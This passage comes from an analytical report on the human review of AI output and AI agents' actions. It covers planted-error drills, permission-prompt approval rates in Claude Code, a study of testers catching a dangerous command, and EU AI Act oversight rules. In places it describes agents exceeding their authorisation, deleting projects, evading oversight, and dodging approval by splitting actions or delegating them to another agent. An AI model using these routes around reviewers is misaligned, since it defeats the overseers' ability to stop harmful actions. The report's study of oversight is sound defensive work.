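This assumes that the number of drafts and the damage from each error stay the same. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The same thing could happen to a firm that responds to a better AI by producing far more reports. Total harm could also rise if the AI stops making small mistakes but still makes the occasional disastrous one.

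### Training people on failures

Letting a reviewer see the AI fail before she relies on it can correct her estimate of how often it fails. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process using an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some of them saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. The study then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

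People who had experienced the failures checked more, but still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked least. The experiment was small, but it measured checking directly. It also suggests that experiencing failures increases checking beyond the effect of a written warning. A warning alone had led Kupfer's participants to open more applicants' pages.

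The training might wear off. An analyst who saw ten wrong drafts on her first day and then 500 good ones would probably trust her recent experience more. Repeating the training every few months would be an obvious precaution, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would need to be repeated.

### Feedback can make rare errors easier to miss

Telling reviewers after every item whether they were right may worsen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger in experiments that gave this feedback than in those that gave none. When targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that people were right to see nothing, so they learn to expect nothing next time.

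In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, results were better when people got feedback. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so the feedback often revealed its errors. If it had been wrong once in a hundred puzzles, the same feedback would mostly have confirmed that accepting its answers was fine.

A firm could instead tell the analyst about the errors she missed without congratulating her on each correct approval. Whoever discovers the wrong sales growth figure would send her the page, the correct figure and the line in the accounts. The firm could also send periodic summaries. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that feedback after a block of items enlarged the effect, but their evidence on this came from only one publication.

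Some researchers have gone further and given people false feedback that exaggerates how many targets they missed. This makes people report more targets, but in one experiment with mammograms it made them report too many. If an employer lied to its staff about their mistakes, they would probably also stop believing its feedback.

### Planted errors

If real errors are too rare to keep reviewers alert, an employer can plant some. Planted errors can test reviewers and might also help them find real errors.

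As a test, they need surprisingly few items. Suppose a firm plants four errors among 200 drafts. An analyst who finds each one with a probability of 70% will miss all four with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or less than 1%. An analyst who never checks will miss all four every time, unless she can see them by reading alone. Unlike an audit of results, this test does not become weaker as the AI improves, because the firm decides how many errors to plant.

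Four planted errors are too few to grade individuals who do check. An analyst who finds 70% of errors on average has a 35% chance of finding two or fewer of the four, and a colleague who averages only 40% has an 18% chance of finding three or more. Even with 40 planted errors, the first analyst's score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A firm could reasonably estimate the average for a team of ten by planting four errors in each person's work, but it shouldn't use the scores to rank them.

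Planted errors also give the analyst more reason to check. If four of 200 drafts contain a planted error, a check has a 1.4% chance of finding one (2% × 70%). If the firm records every miss, a 10-minute check is worthwhile when a miss is as bad for her as losing about 12 hours' work. If she could be caught only through an audit of 5% of reports for real errors, the penalty would have to equal the loss of four weeks' work to justify the same check. But even a careful analyst would miss an average of 1.2 of the four planted errors, so it would be fairer for the firm to act only when someone misses nearly all of them.

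### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters hidden among similar shapes. Each student searched one block of 150 ordinary screens and another that mixed 150 ordinary screens with 50 extra ones, each with a planted target. The order of the blocks varied between students, and half of the students found out immediately after each planted target whether they had spotted it. On the ordinary screens, students found 68.7% of the targets in the block without planted targets and 74.4% in the block with them, with hardly any false alarms in either.

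The improvement did not depend on the feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted targets worked mainly by making targets seem more common. When every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain why. A firm that plants only wrong numbers should therefore not expect its analysts to get better at noticing when a draft leaves out a lawsuit. It could also plant omissions by deleting something important from a correct draft.

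In that experiment, a quarter of the screens contained a planted target. Four errors in 200 drafts would expose someone who never checks, but they might do little to make errors seem common.

Epping and colleagues found a similar benefit in real work. In their field experiment, 290 people competed for small cash prizes by labelling images of blood cells on a medical app. They received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers increased the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

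False alarms can be worth accepting. Suppose planted errors raise the analyst's catch rate on real errors from 60% to 75%, but she also objects to an extra 5% of the correct drafts. In 200 drafts, of which six are wrong, she would catch 0.9 more errors and wrongly object to about ten more drafts. At 24,000 minutes lost per escaped error, the extra catches would save far more time than the needless objections take, unless each objection takes days to resolve.

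Other attempts have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. That result argues against replacing a second reader with planted cases, but it doesn't rule out that they help a single reviewer.

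### From threat images to reliance drills

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

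Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said it made their work more engaging. But governments keep the performance data secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which an organization secretly puts a mistake into an AI system's advice, either by editing the advice or by instructing the system to mislead the user. Users who report the mistake pass, while those who accept it get a warning and, if the problem continues, a training course. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

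In the main example, doctors use AI to draft replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical error. The email system prevents the doctor from sending anything during the drill. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted replies a day would encounter a planted error about once every ten weeks, so the hospital would need most of a year to collect four results. The hospital would learn little about an individual doctor from these drills, and they would hardly make errors seem more common. It would learn more by testing a whole department at once.

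Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial to test whether drills work, which they have not shown. About 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted mistakes followed by feedback. The trial would show whether the drills made students less likely to accept wrong advice, and whether the students also rejected more good advice as a result.

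### The costs of planting errors

A planted error can do serious damage if it reaches a client or patient. The analyst who finds 70% of errors will miss an average of 1.2 planted ones in every 200 drafts, and the firm must remove all of them before the drafts go out. As the AI improves, planted errors will outnumber real ones. If the real error rate were 0.3%, she would miss only about 0.2 real errors in the same 200 drafts, so a careless removal process could easily do more harm than the AI. Hunter and colleagues say that in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, drills should be run only in a separate training environment.

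Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. If someone plants errors by changing one digit in a table, reviewers may start looking for little else. They may also warn each other when a test is under way. Planted errors copied from the AI's past mistakes would be harder to recognise and closer to the errors that reviewers need to catch.

Planting errors can also affect trust. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees may feel anxious because their employer could trick them at any moment, become too sceptical of the AI, or switch to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose of the drills afterwards. A firm could also announce in advance that it plants errors, without revealing where. This should not spoil the benefit if Becker and colleagues are right that planted targets work by making targets seem more common.

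### Near misses that look like success

Organizations, like individual reviewers, can misjudge the risk of errors. A near miss is an event that could have ended badly but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed because of a problem, or had the problem and survived by chance. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

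Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. Those who knew seemed to treat the near misses as evidence that the danger was small.

A firm could relax its checks on AI output because it has seen no harm from errors. If each error that reaches a client has a 5% chance of causing visible harm, a firm could send out ten errors in a year and still have a 60% chance of seeing no harm. Its managers might take this as proof that the checks were working and raise the analysts' quotas.

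To avoid this, the firm would need to record how each error was found. If the analyst found the 14% by comparing it with the accounts, the check worked. If a client's accountant happened to notice it the day before an investment decision, the firm should count that as a failed check, even though nobody lost any money.

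## How people review the actions of AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent often has to judge an action before it happens, and may have to do so hundreds of times a day, whereas an analyst with a finished draft can compare it with the accounts. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who use agents to write code, run tests and manage files on their own computers.

### Prompts, plans and finished work

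Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up an old project. The agent may start by writing a plan, which she can accept or reject. While it works, it shows her permission prompts, each for a single action such as deleting a folder or running a script. She then receives the finished work, usually with the changed lines marked.

A developer can check an agent's finished work by running it and reading the changes, and she can check a plan against what she wanted. A permission prompt is harder to check because she has to predict what a command will do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command's effects may never appear in the finished code. A command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code, so even a careful review at the end can't replace checking the action itself.

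An approval prompt may not contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. To check it, the reviewer would have to read the script.

The inequality suggests that she often won't. Suppose one action in 10,000 would destroy two days of her work, or 960 minutes. She would certainly notice the loss, and a check would prevent it 70% of the time. Checking an action is worth 0.0001 × 0.7 × 960 minutes, or about 4 seconds of her time. If she can see that the action is a deletion, and one deletion in 500 is harmful, a check is worth about 80 seconds. She gains by reading deletions carefully and approving most other actions at a glance. Her employer may want more care, because an agent can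 also delete a database that hundreds of other people depend on.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about agents' permission requests, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 48% said they read requests carefully in general, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. Another admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

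Approving routine requests at a glance is sensible only if the glance is enough to tell them from dangerous ones.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

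An approval rate alone can't show whether a programmer reviews an agent's actions carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 permission prompts are for dangerous actions. A careful programmer rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that looked odd. A careless one rejects 30 at random, which stops 0.3 dangerous actions on average. Both approve 97% of the prompts, while a programmer who made no mistakes would approve 99%.

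The 39% shows that users are willing to say no, but it doesn't show that they examine plans more closely, since a plan is far more likely to be unacceptable than a single command. A safe plan may still not be what the programmer wanted. Among the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. A plan reveals misunderstandings early, and the programmer can recognise one without opening a file. Rejecting a bad plan may also save her an afternoon, so she has a strong personal incentive to read it.

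The 97% also excludes actions that users had allowed in advance to run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off entirely.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%, so some of them may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. That could be reasonable when actions are easy to undo,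 but interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file with no backup won't recover the file.

### One dangerous command

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

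Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, an AI system that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer.

The testers stopped only six of the commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

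The testers approved six out of seven dangerous commands, but this may not show how programmers behave at work, because the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own code or on real projects, so a command that wiped the test environment would have destroyed nothing they cared about. In the inequality, L was close to zero, and hardly any check was worth the effort. This alone could produce a very low catch rate, even among people who are careful at work. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this explanation, since 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, but they may have assumed that the evaluation was about their coding.

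People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones (the prevalence effect), so the rarity of dangerous commands would also lead reviewers to miss them. This rarity makes the study more realistic, but dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, so reviewers may find them even harder to catch there.

Participants would probably also have caught more dangerous commands if they had known to look for them. Hiding the study's purpose was still the right choice for measuring everyday behaviour, since nobody warns a programmer that a dangerous command is coming. But an employer can tell programmers that stopping such commands is part of their job.

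Testing each person once would not make anyone less careful, and with 1,053 testers, the average has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. But one test per person can't distinguish a group in which one person in seven catches nearly everything from a group in which everyone catches one command in seven. An employer should choose its reviewers better in the first case and change their working conditions in the second.

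The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Fatigue and habit are obvious explanations, but the testers may also have reasonably learned that prompts were usually harmless. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one prompt in 20 is dangerous, about as firmly as if she had seen 20 prompts and one had been dangerous. After 50 safe prompts, her estimate would fall to one in 70. The value of a check would drop by about 70%, as the catch rate did. The starting figures are invented, but they show that a steep decline can occur without fatigue.

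The testers who saw the command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, since anyone who approved prompts quickly would have reached the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen, so it is unclear how much this matters.

### Better results with plainer prompts

People with nothing at stake can do much better than the testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

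The participants had no more at stake than the testers, since no real money or accounts were involved. But Yan described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were ones to block. Any of these differences might explain the higher catch rate. An action can also go beyond a request without being dangerous. Participants may have refused the lounge pass because they didn't want it, and 88% of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested either.

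The same experiment suggests that the number of prompts is not the only reason people approve too much. Another group first chose whether the assistant should always act, never act or ask when it came to spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they were no more selective and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had mostly chosen "ask", and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Yan kept recruiting people for this group after filling the others, so the groups may have differed somewhat.

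### How good is the classifier?

The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a system that blocked every action would have scored 100% on the dangerous commands. The tester study doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

Those tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something its user had not authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person who knows what she meant has an advantage in such cases. The tester study could not reveal this advantage because its commands were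 clearly dangerous.

Anthropic wrote at the time that automated review was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. The August announcement still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how much a careful engineer would catch on such a system.

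Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, since it published the figures while making automated review the default, and an agent that runs without interruption is a more attractive product. Gomes and McPeak, at the rival company Cursor, gave a similar reason for launching automated review: people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. This only weakly confirms the result, because Cursor has the same commercial interest. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

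A company's interest could influence which commands the study used and which results the company published, though it would not make the testers less careful. An independent group could repeat the study with people working on their own projects, use realistic commands of varying difficulty, and count false alarms.

Anthropic has some evidence from real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The main objection to the tester study, that the testers had nothing to lose, does not apply to these users.

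But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 in every 1,000 manually approved sessions and 30 in every 1,000 automatically reviewed ones. Serious harm would then occur in about 0.6 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.7 per 1,000 automatic ones, so the automatic sessions would have the higher rate instead. Users also chose which mode to use, and people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

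### Careful with code, less careful with actions

People who carefully review the code their AI agents write don't necessarily look closely at the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

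Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action, and the developers were most relaxed about letting agents reach the internet or connected tools. But 21% said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

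This doesn't fit well with the inequality, which predicts more checking where errors do more damage. These developers may have other safeguards, or the damage might fall on other people. The survey can't show whether either explanation is right, and it relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits. Only 20% of them logged or audited what their agents did, so few of their employers could find out from a record either.

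### When approval goes wrong

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. The way users reviewed the agents' actions contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. A few reports involved both.

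In one case, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off during the next job, when the agent deleted 90% of the project.

The 80 reports don't prove that switching off prompts causes more harm. They make up 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with prompts off. If that share were typical, sessions without prompts would account for about a quarter of the reports even if prompts prevented no accidents. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 tools and an earlier period, and sessions without prompts may include many more actions. To measure how much prompts help, someone would need to count the actions run with and without them as well as the accidents.

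Errors with files are far easier to notice than errors in a sales figure. In the reports that showed when the user found out about the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably larger, since people can't report what they never discover. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

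A programmer whose own files are at risk has a better reason to check an agent's actions than an analyst whose mistakes may never come to light. Yet many programmers still switch off the approval prompts, which suggests that a lack of personal consequences is not always why people skip checks. Zhong and colleagues think users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. If a check saves 4 seconds on average but takes 15, a programmer can reasonably skip it, even though doing so will occasionally lose them two days' work.

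### Reviewing agents' code over several months

An agent's finished code usually gets a separate review before it becomes part of a project. The proposed change is called a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how reviewers' behaviour changed as they saw more pull requests from agents. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on public software projects during about seven months of 2025.

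Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. When they divided each person's reviews into tenths, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Although 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so.

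In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. This comparison covers all reviewers in each month rather than following individuals, so changes in who was reviewing may explain part of the change.

The agents may have earned more trust. Their makers updated them during the period, and reviewers may have learned which tasks agents do well. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that the agents just improved for everyone. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, though they could have improved in other ways.

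Workload is another possible explanation. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Requests presumably spent most of that time in a queue, so reviewers could still have spent less time on each one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said they sometimes approved agents' code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who said this also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. Workload alone doesn't explain why approval of human-written code fell, unless reviewers saved their attention for their colleagues' work.

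Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for rising approvals, meaning that reviewers look less closely after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on. Suppose approving reviews contain an average of 0.3 comments and other reviews 1.3. A rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then cut comments by about 14%, even if reviewers read the code just as carefully. Better code would cut them further. Reviewers were also far from approving everything by reflex, since fewer than half of the reviews in the last tenth were approvals.

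The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so reviewers could have approved more changes because the later ones contained fewer faults or because the reviewers had become worse at catching them. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by counting how often approved changes later caused bugs or had to be reversed, or by planting faulty changes to see whether experienced reviewers caught fewer of them.

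### When more escalation catches less

An organization might respond to all this by sending more of an agent's actions to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how that could backfire. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and escalates the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer becomes less reliable as the number of reviews grows. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action on review number n is

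r(n) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)}

A reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to slip. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Their chance of catching one is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. Of these, 83 were dangerous or at least needed approval. The table gives the results for three capacities.

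| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's first 65 reviews are worth about 49 fully attentive ones, and each later review is worth a fifth of a fully attentive one. If the guard escalates everything, safe actions use up much of the reviewer's attention, and many dangerous ones arrive when the reviewer is already tired. If it escalates only the 80 riskiest actions, a few dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the others.

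Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never tired, the same simulation would favour escalating everything, because the reviewer would catch every dangerous action. The capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% floor are all assumptions, and no one has fitted them to real reviewers. The formula also doesn't include breaks, although hospital staff cleaned their hands more reliably after longer rests between shifts.

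The levels in the table also can't be applied to ordinary work, because two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, while nearly all real ones are safe. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which were risky. The most cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the most pragmatic called 87 safe.

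Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, when Turan's simulated reviewer would have caught them all. The testers' results are the closest thing to a measured curve. If reviewers at work did no better, they would approve at least four out of five of the dangerous actions they saw, no matter how many actions the organization escalated to them.

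## Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Companies and lawmakers often treat a human in the loop as a safeguard against dangerous actions by AI systems. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The dangerous action reaches a person before it takes effect.
2. The person examines it.
3. The person can recognise the danger.
4. The person is able and willing to stop it.

If all four are true, the person stops the action, so the system is safer than it would be without a reviewer.

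Suppose an AI agent manages a company's customer database, and an engineer has to approve any large change. The agent proposes deleting 40,000 inactive accounts. Some of them belong to customers who pay every month but rarely log in, so the deletion would be a serious mistake.

### From the proposal to the refusal

The deletion might never reach the engineer. The agent could split it into 400 deletions, each too small to need approval, or pass the job to another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask one that has it, which then treats the request as legitimate. Telling the agent to ask first is weak protection. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that training may lead an agent to evade human oversight even when its instructions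 clearly forbid this.

The company can build the approval step into the database instead. If the database totals each day's deletions and refuses large totals without the engineer's approval, splitting or delegating the job won't get around her. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend checking authorisation at every privileged action and giving each agent only the permissions its task needs. These controls work well, but only against dangers the company has foreseen.

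Once the request reaches the engineer, she may approve it without looking, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a plainly dangerous command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the person who approves an agent's actions is often also using it to do her own work. The best reply is that people are more willing to check when checking takes less effort or when someone audits them. But this defends only those approval steps whose designers have provided such working conditions.

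Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that organizations usually adopt an algorithm because it does a task better than people, then ask people to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than doing the task. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. People may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes as they do less of the work themselves. Green cites research on London police officers, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

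However, a reviewer can be worse than the AI at the task and still catch some of its errors if she has information that it lacks. The engineer may remember that "inactive" in this database means only that a customer hasn't logged in lately. Green also mentions a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Reviewers are likely to do worst when their only information is the agent's own account of what it is doing.

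Finally, the engineer may recognise the danger and fail to prevent it, perhaps because her manager wants the clean-up finished by Friday. An approval prompt is better here than a stop button because she can prevent the deletion simply by not approving it. With a stop button, she has to react before the agent finishes, and it may finish within seconds. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers also need the authority to pause the work, withdraw the agent's access to tools and roll back its actions. Her employer can make her more willing to object by not penalising reasonable false alarms.

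False alarms matter because people often block actions they should allow. Green reports that American judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in detention. A company has to weigh the harm its reviewers prevent against the useful actions they block.

### How the links multiply

Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions reach the reviewer. She examines 30% of those, recognises the danger in 70% of the ones she examines, and stops 95% of the ones she recognises. The share of dangerous actions she stops is

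0.90 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.18

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it matters which link an organization improves.

| Change | Share of dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| She stops every danger she recognises | 19% |
| Every dangerous action reaches her | 20% |
| She recognises 90% of the dangers she examines | 23% |
| She examines 80% of the actions that reach her | 48% |

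Training alone could never raise the total above 26%, even if she learned to recognise every danger she looked at.

In practice, the links depend on each other. If she examined 80% of the actions without any extra time, she would have less than half as long for each. Her recognition rate might then fall from 70% to 30%, and she would stop only 21% of the dangerous actions instead of 48%. The dependence can also improve the result. A reviewer may choose to examine the actions that look most suspicious, whose dangers are probably the easiest to recognise. A company should therefore measure how often reviewers recognise dangers among the actions they examine in their ordinary work, rather than multiply percentages taken from separate studies.

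Stopping 18% of dangerous actions makes the system safer if nothing else changes. But the company might give the agent wider access because it trusts the engineer to catch mistakes. If the agent then attempted over 22% more dangerous actions, more would get through than with the original access and no reviewer.

Careless approval could also make future agents harder to review. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate and train AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that. They describe this feedback loop as possible but do not show that it has happened.

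### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, while one that tidies a programmer's files would not. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

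According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation and keep any of its logs that they control for at least six months.

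The EU has postponed these duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The table compares the two articles with what the argument for human approval needs.

| Premise | What the Act requires | What the argument also needs |
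|---|---|---|
| The action reaches a person | Oversight measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and use | Evidence that dangerous actions do not bypass the reviewer |
| The person examines it | Awareness of automation bias, and necessary support | Enough time and reason to check, and evidence that checks happen |
| The person can recognise the danger | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | A measured catch rate |
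| The person is able and willing to stop it | Authority, and a way to override or stop the system | Evidence that reviewers can use this power in time and without suffering for it |

The largest gap is that a reviewer can know all about automation bias and still never examine a file. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but does not require one to be present. It argues that until late 2027, only contracts can determine whether a system has a real human fallback.

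Neither article expressly requires a company to prove that its reviewers check anything. Article 14's nearest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

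Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act implies a duty to do more than warn reviewers about automation bias. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think someone has to assess whether the measures against the bias work. They also point out that the Act explicitly gives the duty concerning automation bias to providers, but deployers control the workload and working conditions that help to cause it. They consider it plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty.

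Such a duty would be hard to enforce. If the engineer approved the deletion in three seconds, she may have been careless, or she may have checked the accounts before the prompt appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier say that a single decision will rarely prove bias, and suggest that experts look at the conditions of review, including the decisions' time stamps. Five hundred large deletions in a row, each approved in three seconds, would be much stronger evidence that she wasn't checking them.

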